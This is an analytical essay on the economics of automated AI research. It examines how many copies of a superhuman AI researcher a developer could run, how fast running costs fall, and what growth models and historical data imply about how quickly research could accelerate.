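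Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has looked at whether AI systems can do long tasks for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost, with caps ranging from a quarter to a thirty-second. Models pass fewer tasks as the tasks get longer, but their successful runs are more likely to stay under the cap. This mildly supports Chan and colleagues' assumption, since it suggests that running costs don't grow faster than human costs as tasks get longer. However, the long tasks that models can already do may be unusually well suited to them.

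An m in the tens or hundreds therefore seems quite likely for the first superhuman designer. An m above 10,000 is possible, but only if the system used far more computation per day of work than any current agent normally does.

### The interval if the first designer is very expensive

Suppose m is 100,000. The developer can run only 200 copies, so it has crossed the individual threshold but has just a tenth of the copies it needs to match its staff in number. If its stock of chips stays the same, it has to make the system ten times cheaper to run. When running costs fall by a factor of g each year, the wait is

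years = log(10) / log(g)

The wait is about two years at a rate of 3.22 times a year and about seven months at 50 times a year. Both rates are within the published range.

In the most extreme case, where m is 20 million, one copy of the system would use all of the developer's inference compute. Its running cost would have to fall 2,000-fold before the number of copies matched the number of staff, which would take six and a half years at the slower rate and just under two at the faster one. If m is 10,000 or less, there is no wait, at least when comparing numbers of workers.

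### Why published rates of cost decline differ so much

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and instead release a better one at a similar price. When Zhu adjusted for quality using benchmark scores, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent.

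That is an average over the whole market, whereas a developer running copies wants the cheapest way to reach a particular level of ability. Studies that track the cheapest model at a fixed level find much faster declines. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025. Chan and colleagues, citing the underlying study, report that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of performance.

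Gundlach and colleagues found slower declines, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and give three reasons for the difference. They measured the cost of completing a whole benchmark, which falls more slowly than the price of a token because newer models use more tokens. They also left out the period before April 2024, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they had almost ten times as many models for each benchmark. A September 2026 study, summarised on Epoch AI's page about economic impact, found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023.

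Some of these declines come from cheaper hardware and from companies accepting lower profit margins, neither of which helps a developer trying to run more copies on chips it already owns. To isolate the effect of better software, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which sell for close to cost because anyone can run them, and then removed the effect of hardware getting about 30 per cent cheaper each year. The remaining decline was a factor of 3.22 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. On a set of maths problems, it was 3.28.

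| Estimate | What it measures | Decline per year | Time for a tenfold decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | List price per token across the market, adjusted for quality | 1.7 times | 4.5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, software only | Cost of a given science score, using open-weight models | 3.22 times | 2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all causes | Cost of a given benchmark score | 5 to 10 times | 12 to 17 months |
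| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost of a given score on five benchmarks | 13 times | 11 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a given level of performance | 9 to 900 times | 4 to 13 months |

For a developer with a fixed stock of chips, the software-only rate is the most suitable type of rate, but it might understate progress for a system at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by 31 times a year, against 1.7 times for the lowest range. This is plausible because the first system to do something is usually inefficient, and its developers haven't yet had time to improve it. The same would be true of a newly superhuman designer, and its developer could assign some of the copies to making themselves more efficient.

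However, a cheap model that matches an expensive one on a benchmark may not match it at research. Developers can train a small model for a particular kind of test, and test questions can leak into training data. Zhu checked for leaks and found signs consistent with them in six of the nine benchmarks that the check could cover. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it cut the estimated annual rate of decline by more than half under the two methods that had given the fastest declines. He also tried to measure the price of completed tasks, but could not establish a decline after adjusting for quality. That result is weak evidence in either direction, because he had token counts from only one period and for few of the cheapest models. He says his data can't be used to test Epoch AI's figure of 13.

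A cautious rate for a new frontier system on fixed hardware is therefore about threefold a year, and about tenfold a year is plausible. Fiftyfold a year is well within the range of Epoch AI's 2025 study, but that study measured the price of tokens, not the cost of finishing a job. Part of the decline it found also came from cheaper hardware.

New chips would shorten the wait further. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A developer whose capacity grew 4.6 times a year, and whose software became 3.22 times more efficient, would get its tenfold increase in about ten months. This estimate may count some software gains twice, and it drops the assumption that defines a software intelligence explosion, that the hardware stays fixed.

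### Thinking speed and other uses for the chips

Twenty million researcher-equivalents could be 400,000 copies, each working at 50 times human speed. Running fewer copies at higher speed doesn't change how much work they do in a day unless the faster setting costs more per token, which it often does. Epoch AI's count of digital workers doesn't account for speed.

*Compute Forecast*, part of the 2025 scenario AI 2027, predicted that a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that the hardware used to train a model could run millions of instances of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

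Speed matters most when there are few copies. With m at 100,000, the developer's 200 researcher-equivalents could be four copies working at 50 times human speed. Those four copies could finish a long chain of reasoning in a week, whereas 200 copies at human speed would take nearly a year, as long as a person would.

The estimate of 20 million also uses all of OpenAI's inference compute, most of which serves its customers. At GPT-6 Sol's list prices, 20 million researcher-days would cost about $200 million a day. A developer that used all of this capacity for research would lose most of its income from selling access to its models, and so would have less money to buy more chips.

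OpenAI could instead give the copies a smaller share of its computing power. The *Compute Forecast* assumed that they would use 6 per cent of the company's total. If OpenAI gave them that share and still used 44 per cent for inference, the copies would have about a seventh of the inference compute. The estimate would fall from 20 million researcher-equivalents to 2.7 million, and the highest m at which the copies could match a staff of 2,000 would fall from 10,000 to about 1,400. With m at 100,000, there would be 27 copies, and the wait for them to match that staff, with growth of 3.22 times a year, would increase from two years to more than three and a half.

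Taking chips from training and experiments would raise the number of copies again, but it would also delay the next model. The developer would probably start to slow its own research well before it reached the largest number of copies.

Headcount doesn't measure research output, either. If each copy did the work of 20 average researchers, as the machine in the invented company did, 100 copies could match the staff, and m could be as high as 200,000. If the copies kept having the same ideas and interfered with one another's work, the number needed might be 200,000, and m could be no higher than 100. With m at 100, a copy would cost about $1,000 a day, only slightly more than a well-paid engineer.

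## Economic models of research done by many copies

Running 20 million AI researchers benefits a developer only to the extent that extra researchers speed up research. Economists have modelled that relationship for decades, mostly to explain why economies grow. The Effective Altruism Forum post *second wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that people in that community who use growth models to predict the impact of advanced AI almost always choose the same type, though others exist. That type goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones.

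### The idea production equation

Jones's equation relates the speed of technological progress to the number of researchers and to the level that technology has already reached:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology. For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the efficiency of the algorithms, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability falls. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

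The exponent λ is the parallel penalty. If λ is 1, a thousand times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 32 times as fast (roughly the square root of 1,000). Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same number of researchers halves each time technology doubles.

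When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets more copies run, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then depends on A^(λ − β), and progress accelerates if λ exceeds β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which economists estimate from historical data.

The parallel penalty has a limited effect on the collective threshold because it applies to humans too. If copies get in each other's way as much as people do, 100 machines that each do the work of 20 people match the invented company's staff of 2,000 whether λ is 1 or 0.3. But λ does affect how much faster research goes once the copies outnumber the staff. Ten thousand copies for every person would multiply the pace by 10,000 if λ is 1, by 100 if it is 0.5, and by about 16 if it is 0.3.

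Copies of one model might duplicate one another's work more than people do, because they tend to have the same ideas. Suppose λ is 0.5 for people and 0.3 for copies. Then 2,000 people make progress about 45 times as fast as one person, and it takes about 320,000 copies of average ability to match that speed.

Thinking speed isn't subject to the penalty for working in parallel. A copy that works 45 times as fast as an average researcher makes progress 45 times as fast, if every other step speeds up too. If λ is 0.5 for people, that copy would match the whole staff of 2,000, whereas if λ were 1 it would have to work 2,000 times as fast. So the worse people are at working in parallel, the closer together the individual and collective thresholds are for a machine whose main advantage is speed. This extrapolates the equation a long way, from thousands of researchers down to one.

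### Can enough weak researchers replace a strong one?

The equation assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, because it measures the whole research workforce with a single number, L. A researcher who does twice as much as an average one counts as two, and a very weak one counts as a small fraction of one.

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, argued against this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, using the example of Alec Radford. If the equation were right, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. If each student did a thousandth of Radford's work, 1,001 would be enough. Tadepalli finds this implausible. A thousand students could share plenty of the work in ordinary research, but adding more may not help if none of them can tell which idea is worth pursuing.

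Some economists have tried to estimate how many extra copies of a model an increase in its ability is worth. Cunningham and colleagues treat AI labour as the computing power available for running models, multiplied by a factor that rises with the models' ability. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Estimates of how far developers can trade training against running costs imply that one more point on the index is worth about 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Each copy of a model ten points better would then be worth between 4 and 20 copies of the weaker model. The underlying estimates are from 2023 and come from studies of different tasks and different generations of models. A formula of this kind also cannot represent a problem that a strong model can solve but no number of weaker ones can.

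### Bottleneck tasks

Tadepalli replaces the single number with a list of tasks, such as writing code, finding bugs and choosing what to try next. AI can do a fraction *a* of them, and only people can do the rest. Research needs all the tasks, and doing one extremely well only partly makes up for doing another badly.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far a surplus in one research task can make up for a shortage in another. If σ is 0, research goes at the pace of the slowest task, and a surplus in any other task is useless. The closer σ is to 1, the more a surplus compensates. Tadepalli assumes that σ is below 1, so a severe enough shortage in any one task holds up all the research.

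This puts a ceiling on research capacity, the total research effort that people and copies can supply together. With L human researchers and unlimited copies, the ceiling is

L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which makes the exponent about −2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited copies multiply research capacity by at most 2^2.56, or about 6. If AI can do 90 per cent of them, the limit is about 370.

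His formula for research capacity also applies when the number of copies is limited. The table gives the combined capacity of staff and copies as a multiple of the staff's capacity alone, assuming each copy is as productive as a person on the tasks it can do.

| Copies per human researcher | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 |
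| 10,000 | 5.9 | 315 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a hundred copies per person bring the company's research capacity almost to its ceiling, and another ten million copies in total would add very little. A model that can do 90 per cent of the tasks would multiply research capacity more than fiftyfold if the company had ten thousand copies per person, but with one copy per person it would add nothing, because there wouldn't be enough copies to do the extra tasks.

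Because of the parallel penalty, multiplying research capacity by 366 makes progress only about 19 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. As σ rises from 0 to 0.83, the range Tadepalli considers, the ceiling rises from 2 times to about 59 times when AI can do half the tasks, and from 10 times to about 760,000 times when it can do 90 per cent. His central value for σ comes from GATE, a model Epoch AI built to study the effects of AI on the economy. Models of that kind rely on estimates of how far machinery replaces labour across whole economies, which are weak evidence about AI research in particular.

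Bottlenecks can also exist inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that uses compute for two processes, only one of which AI can help to improve. If both use the same amount at the start, reducing one to zero only halves the total. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process as well. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary growth spurts of this kind because AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of model training than others.

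Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, takes a similar view of research in general. How much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of its tasks that AI can do, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Running more copies increases only AI's productivity at the tasks it can do.

In Tadepalli's model, bottleneck tasks mostly delay the start of the interval rather than lengthen it. As long as only people can do some essential task, any number of AI systems working without people produce nothing, so they can't cross the collective threshold. A single AI system can't cross the individual threshold either, because the best human researcher can at least attempt every task. By the time one system does the whole job better than the best human researcher, no human-only tasks are left to limit output, and the copies' work adds up.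 The interval then depends on how many copies the developer can run and how well they work in parallel.

The interval could be long if people declare the individual threshold early, when a system beats the best researcher at most tasks but can't do the rest. The interval then includes the time it takes to automate the remaining tasks, and buying more chips won't shorten that time.

### Whether AI has been improving fast enough

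In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates every task, though the share that needs people can keep shrinking toward zero. AI systems could therefore speed up research greatly but never do it alone. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on improvements in both capability, which here means the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency on those tasks.

If only efficiency improves, the company gets more and more copies that can do the same tasks, and progress becomes limited by the tasks that still need people, which economists call the Baumol effect. If only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed number of copies over more and more tasks, and research capacity cannot exceed what the staff and those copies can supply together. Both therefore have to improve fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the slower one limits the rate of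 progress.

Tadepalli measures the returns to each kind of improvement as the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both returns have to be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion.

He compares growth in AI's efficiency, about 2.5 times a year, with growth in staff at frontier companies, about 2.4 times a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first by that of the second gives returns of 1.07, so each doubling of research made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. But the efficiency figure combines four estimates, ranging from about 9 per cent a year to 3.22 times a year. The highest is the fall in running costs that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to software.

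He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. He takes the horizon to have doubled every 131 days since 2023 and credits 46 per cent of that growth to better software. He uses the 96 tasks in METR's test whose human completion times METR measured to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. On his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The resulting returns are 3.45, where the quantity that has to double is the ceiling on research capacity.

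The capability estimate depends on the assumption that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Some of the tasks that hold up research may be short but require unusually good judgement, such as deciding whether to trust a surprising result. A trend in task length is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do these.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input. In 49 per cent of the draws, both returns were above 1, the condition for an explosion. In another 37 per cent, only efficiency fell short of that threshold. He says the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80 per cent of draws. The rate of efficiency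 progress also accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

This result concerns what happens after AI has taken over much of the research, so it doesn't directly give the time between the two stages. It does suggest that a company with a handful of expensive copies might wait a long time for efficiency gains to let it run many more, because those gains only just keep pace with the growing difficulty of finding new ones. The historical gains also came from staffs that were more than doubling every year.

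Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out experiment compute, which he describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and superhuman research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. The model would treat a system that chose research directions better than any human as only doing that task more efficiently. Within a single task, he still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so the objection about first-year students applies there too. He thinks the assumption is easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

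Cunningham and colleagues take a less detailed approach and reach a slightly more cautious conclusion about the present. They ask how much a small improvement in AI has to speed up AI research for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those points must roughly double research productivity, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point. They put the current gain at about 9 per cent per point, based on AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them. A doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies research productivity by only about 1.5, which isn't enough. They add that the gain has been increasing, that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and that a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future remains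 possible.

In their model, better AI helps only by getting more research out of the computing power that runs the copies. *TasteVal* (2026), a comparison of AI systems' research taste with that of human experts, adds that an AI with better taste also gets more out of the computing power spent on experiments. When the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, uses the *TasteVal* estimate of how quickly taste improves instead of its older value, the share of simulations in which improving taste can sustain an acceleration by itself rises from 51 to 88 per cent. This is a very large effect for one uncertain number, and it gives better models an advantage over more copies.

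In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about bottlenecks, finding that they don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In one simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Their model includes the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research, so it doesn't describe what one company could do with the chips it has.

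### Research that copies can't share

In a model with a parallel penalty, adding enough researchers can still speed up research by any amount. If λ is 0.5, for example, a thousandfold speed-up takes a million times as many researchers. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, disagrees that the speed-up is unlimited, because he thinks there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once.

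In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a summary of his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell (2026) begins by contrasting making goods with having ideas. A company that doubles everything it uses to make goods can at least make twice as many. But if two research teams do the same work, the second copy of the result is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful pieces and combine the results.

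Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to make its robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because the engineers have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. He calls such tools "parallelization technology" and includes Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents. How much research a company does depends on which is scarcer, researchers or the tools for using them together.

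If the hypothetical company's tools allow at most 5,000 researchers to work together usefully, replacing its 2,000 staff with 20 million equally good copies would give it only two and a half times as much effective research labour, whatever the value of λ. To go faster, it would first have to invent better tools for coordinating the copies.

The effect of full automation depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the limit never matters, and the usual models are right. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it increase indefinitely. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which of these cases is likely.

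He gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. Some calculations in a training run or experiment depend on earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once without making any single one finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work, which gets harder as there are more of them. They can't get around the limit by trying every possible experiment, because a model with 10 trillion parameters has far too many possible settings to store, let alone test.

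The limit on how many researchers can work together would probably be higher for copies than for people. Trammell points out that new copies need no training and can share code and experiment logs, so he thinks switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large, one-time increase in that limit. This makes the human staff easier for copies to match, as in Yudkowsky's argument about slow human communication. The limit would therefore restrict the acceleration after the collective threshold much more than it would delay the threshold itself.

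Similarity between copies is a disadvantage. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says they are much less varied today.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues for a stricter limit. His model divides a task into small decisions. Some are routine, and an AI agent can make them from what it already knows. Others are novel, and someone has to think them through. He compares the novel share with the part of a computer program that can't run in parallel. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, states that if a fraction s of a job has to run in sequence, then N processors speed it up by

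1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

The speed-up never exceeds 1/s, however large N becomes. If a tenth of AI research consists of novel decisions, even unlimited copies make it only ten times faster. Tadepalli's model has the same limit when AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and σ is 0. Most of the difference between Liang's 10-fold speed-up and Tadepalli's 370-fold one therefore comes from different assumptions about whether progress on routine work can make up for slow progress on the hard part.

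Liang applies this to recursive self-improvement. He expects AI to take over and parallelise routine work, such as tuning settings and running larger versions of existing experiments. He says new architectures and training methods come from insights that depend on earlier insights, so more copies don't produce them any sooner. However, a copy that thinks a hundred times faster gets through the sequence of insights in a hundredth of the time.

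If Liang is right, the time between the two stages could be very short for a fast machine. The human staff also has to wait for the next insight, so a machine that reaches it sooner than the best person, with some copies to do the routine work, would soon be ahead of the staff. A superhuman designer that was more insightful but no faster might also match the staff quickly, but more copies would add little to its lead.

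The weakness of Liang's argument is that he assumes insight comes in sequence but doesn't demonstrate it. He acknowledges that his simulations calculate the consequences of his assumptions, and he presents the model as a framework, not a proof. Much of it concerns how much human effort a task needs when people direct AI agents, and there is little evidence that it carries over to AI systems thinking for themselves. When nobody knows which idea will work, ten researchers can try ten ideas at once and find the successful one sooner, even if nobody thinks any faster. Trammell's remark about Einstein and Bohr also suggests that a second mind can help with insight, provided it is different from the first. Liang says his framework is most likely to fail because of AI systems that learn while they work, since they would gradually turn novel decisions into routine ones.

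### When experiments are scarce

Even very good ideas usually have to be tested, which requires chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Their model adapts the idea production equation so that research effort combines thinking and experiment compute, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other.

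If σ is above 1, extra thinking can replace chips, because researchers can plan experiments more carefully or learn the same thing from smaller ones. An explosion then requires only the usual condition that λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort however many copies a company runs. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think that fairly implausible, because it would mean that even a human staff of constant size could set off an explosion.

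They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company trying to minimise the cost of its research will use more of whichever input gets relatively cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how easily one input can replace the other. Computing power got much cheaper compared with researchers, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which means that thinking and computing power are strong substitutes.

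But the companies may have needed the extra computing power just to keep up, because an experiment close to the size of the latest model needs more chips as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated another version that counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more thinking without more experiments would add nothing.

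The data don't settle which version is right. If computing power were all that mattered, adding the size of the training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the answer, but it reversed it, which counts against the optimistic estimate. The pessimistic estimate rests on worse data, because Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company spent on research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in that year, in which experiments used about 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs only 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant,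 but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Both estimates also rest on only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu report similar patterns when they change the sample or the way they calculate prices, but one change to the price of computing power cuts the optimistic estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. That is slightly below 1, the value above which copies can get around a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues, whose group includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps with AI in place of people to save money.

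If the optimistic estimate is right, copies could outperform a company's staff and keep speeding up research, subject to the parallel penalty and any limit like the one Trammell describes. If the pessimistic estimate is right, the interval between the two stages could still be very short. The number of experiments the company can run already limits what its staff can achieve, so copies could match the staff by planning those experiments equally well. But crossing the collective threshold would barely change the pace of research, because 20 million copies would propose far more experiments than the company could run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also identifies a minimum generation time as particularly likely to slow the process.

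Better researchers might still help. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a parameter for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large ones. A researcher who can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. If AI systems extrapolated no better than people, this parameter would not affect whether an explosion happens. If a superhuman designer extrapolated much better, the company would learn far more from the same chips, and it might need only a few copies.

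## Historical data on research returns and the length of an acceleration

Nobody can measure the returns to research, r, for a fully automated loop until one exists, so economists estimate r from historical data by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort on it grew. These estimates can be used to calculate how many months AI progress would take to become several times faster once AI systems do all the research. The result is a benchmark for judging whether a given interval between the individual and collective thresholds is long or short.

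### Estimating r from past progress

The parameter r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If both have grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of quality divided by that of effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate r this way for algorithms of all kinds in their 2025 report for Forethought. On large problems, the typical family of algorithms became about 28 per cent more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. That makes r about 4, though Eth and Davidson warn that this figure is particularly suspect.

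Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β from periods of steady growth, but they can learn little about λ and β separately. In the idea production equation, technology grows at a constant rate only when λ times the growth rate of researchers equals β times the growth rate of technology, so many pairs of values with the same ratio fit equally well. To estimate λ and β separately, economists need periods when research effort sped up or slowed down sharply, and most technologies have had few of these.

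The best-known historical study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Chan and colleagues cite it for the finding that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. This is evidence that β is positive, but r can still be well above 1. Davidson has estimated r at about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though both estimates may be somewhat too high. They are also based on research spending, which covers equipment as well as labour. Only labour grows in a software intelligence explosion, so they overstate r for that case.

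Estimates for software are lower. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of image recognition halved roughly every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and put r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r at 0.8, which means that a chess program doing its own research would improve more and more slowly. Eth and Davidson also list Epoch AI's figures for reinforcement learning (1.6), linear programming (1.1) and programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true (3.5).

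Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The central values of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes values below 1. At the lowest bound, r = 0.38, doubling all the research ever done would make the software only 30 per cent better.

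### What a value of r implies

Eth and Davidson explain the role of r with a model in which AI researchers only write papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the first three doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total.

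The general rule follows from this. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers do it, so it takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. Tripling the number of papers corresponds to an r of 0.63, and raising it by half corresponds to 1.71.

The report applies the rule to a scenario in which AI has just taken over all AI research and software first doubles in a month. With r at 3, the following doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. With r at 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. In the second case, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson compare, very roughly, with today's combined progress from better software, better chips and higher spending. So even if r is below 1, which would rule out a runaway acceleration, software could still improve very fast for a year.

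Their initial best guess for r is 1 to 4. This allows for improvements that studies of training efficiency don't measure, such as fine-tuning a finished model or giving it tools, and for new capabilities. Each of these two factors might double the estimate. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because a software-only explosion would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling would take 71 per cent as long as the last if r were 2, and twice as long if r were 0.5.

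### Why the data are weak

That cut is a guess about how to correct the most serious fault in the data. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers over the period the estimates cover, and it may have caused some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers. More chips allow more experiments. They also let researchers look for algorithms that work only at larger scales. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training compute is high and relatively small ones when it is low. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers would have to keep searching at a scale where they had already found the easiest ideas.

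Eth and Davidson have a partial answer. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time. Small experiments can also help predict how large systems will behave. For example, OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But this helps only if the experiments that matter can stay small, and the company data that Whitfill and Wu analysed are not enough to tell whether they can.

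Counting researchers is also difficult. Ho and Whitfill count the different authors who published papers in a subfield, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed to the progress. If software doubles every 12 months and the number of authors doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5. But if the true research effort, including the neighbours, also doubles every 12 months, r is 1. Drawing the boundary too widely can also make r too high or too low, unless the extra people increased at the same rate as the relevant ones.

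The estimates also measure the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, whereas the number of copies depends on the computing power needed to run it. Nobody knows whether research has had similar returns on both. Finally, economists have tested the underlying equations on technologies that improved by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. Ho and Whitfill themselves describe the data and assumptions in this debate as shakier than most people realise, and recommend experiments as the best way to improve the evidence.

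### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues use these numbers to estimate how quickly AI progress would accelerate after full automation. They average the central estimates for the three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), or 2^0.39, which is about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the last.
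2. For progress to become ten times faster, software has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. They round this up to 9.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software alone doubles the efficiency of training.
4. The nine doublings together take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The software would have improved more than 350-fold on the same chips.

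The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the pace that human researchers achieve now, so its automated workforce only just matches them at first. The 17 months start at the collective threshold, where the interval ends. A developer that could run many copies per researcher would start much faster. With a λ of 1.40, about five equally good copies for every human researcher would make progress ten times as fast on the first day, if nothing else slowed them down. The 17-month figure therefore applies when superhuman designers are scarce, which is also when a long interval is most likely.

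### A parallel penalty above 1

The usual idea production equation doesn't allow a λ of 1.40; *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives 1 as the upper limit. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make research 2.6 times as fast, so there would be a bonus for working in parallel instead of a penalty. The more likely explanation is that computing power grew as well and the estimates attributed some of its effects to researchers, though researchers might also benefit somewhat from one another's company. The result could also be noise, because λ is hard to separate from β when growth is fairly steady.

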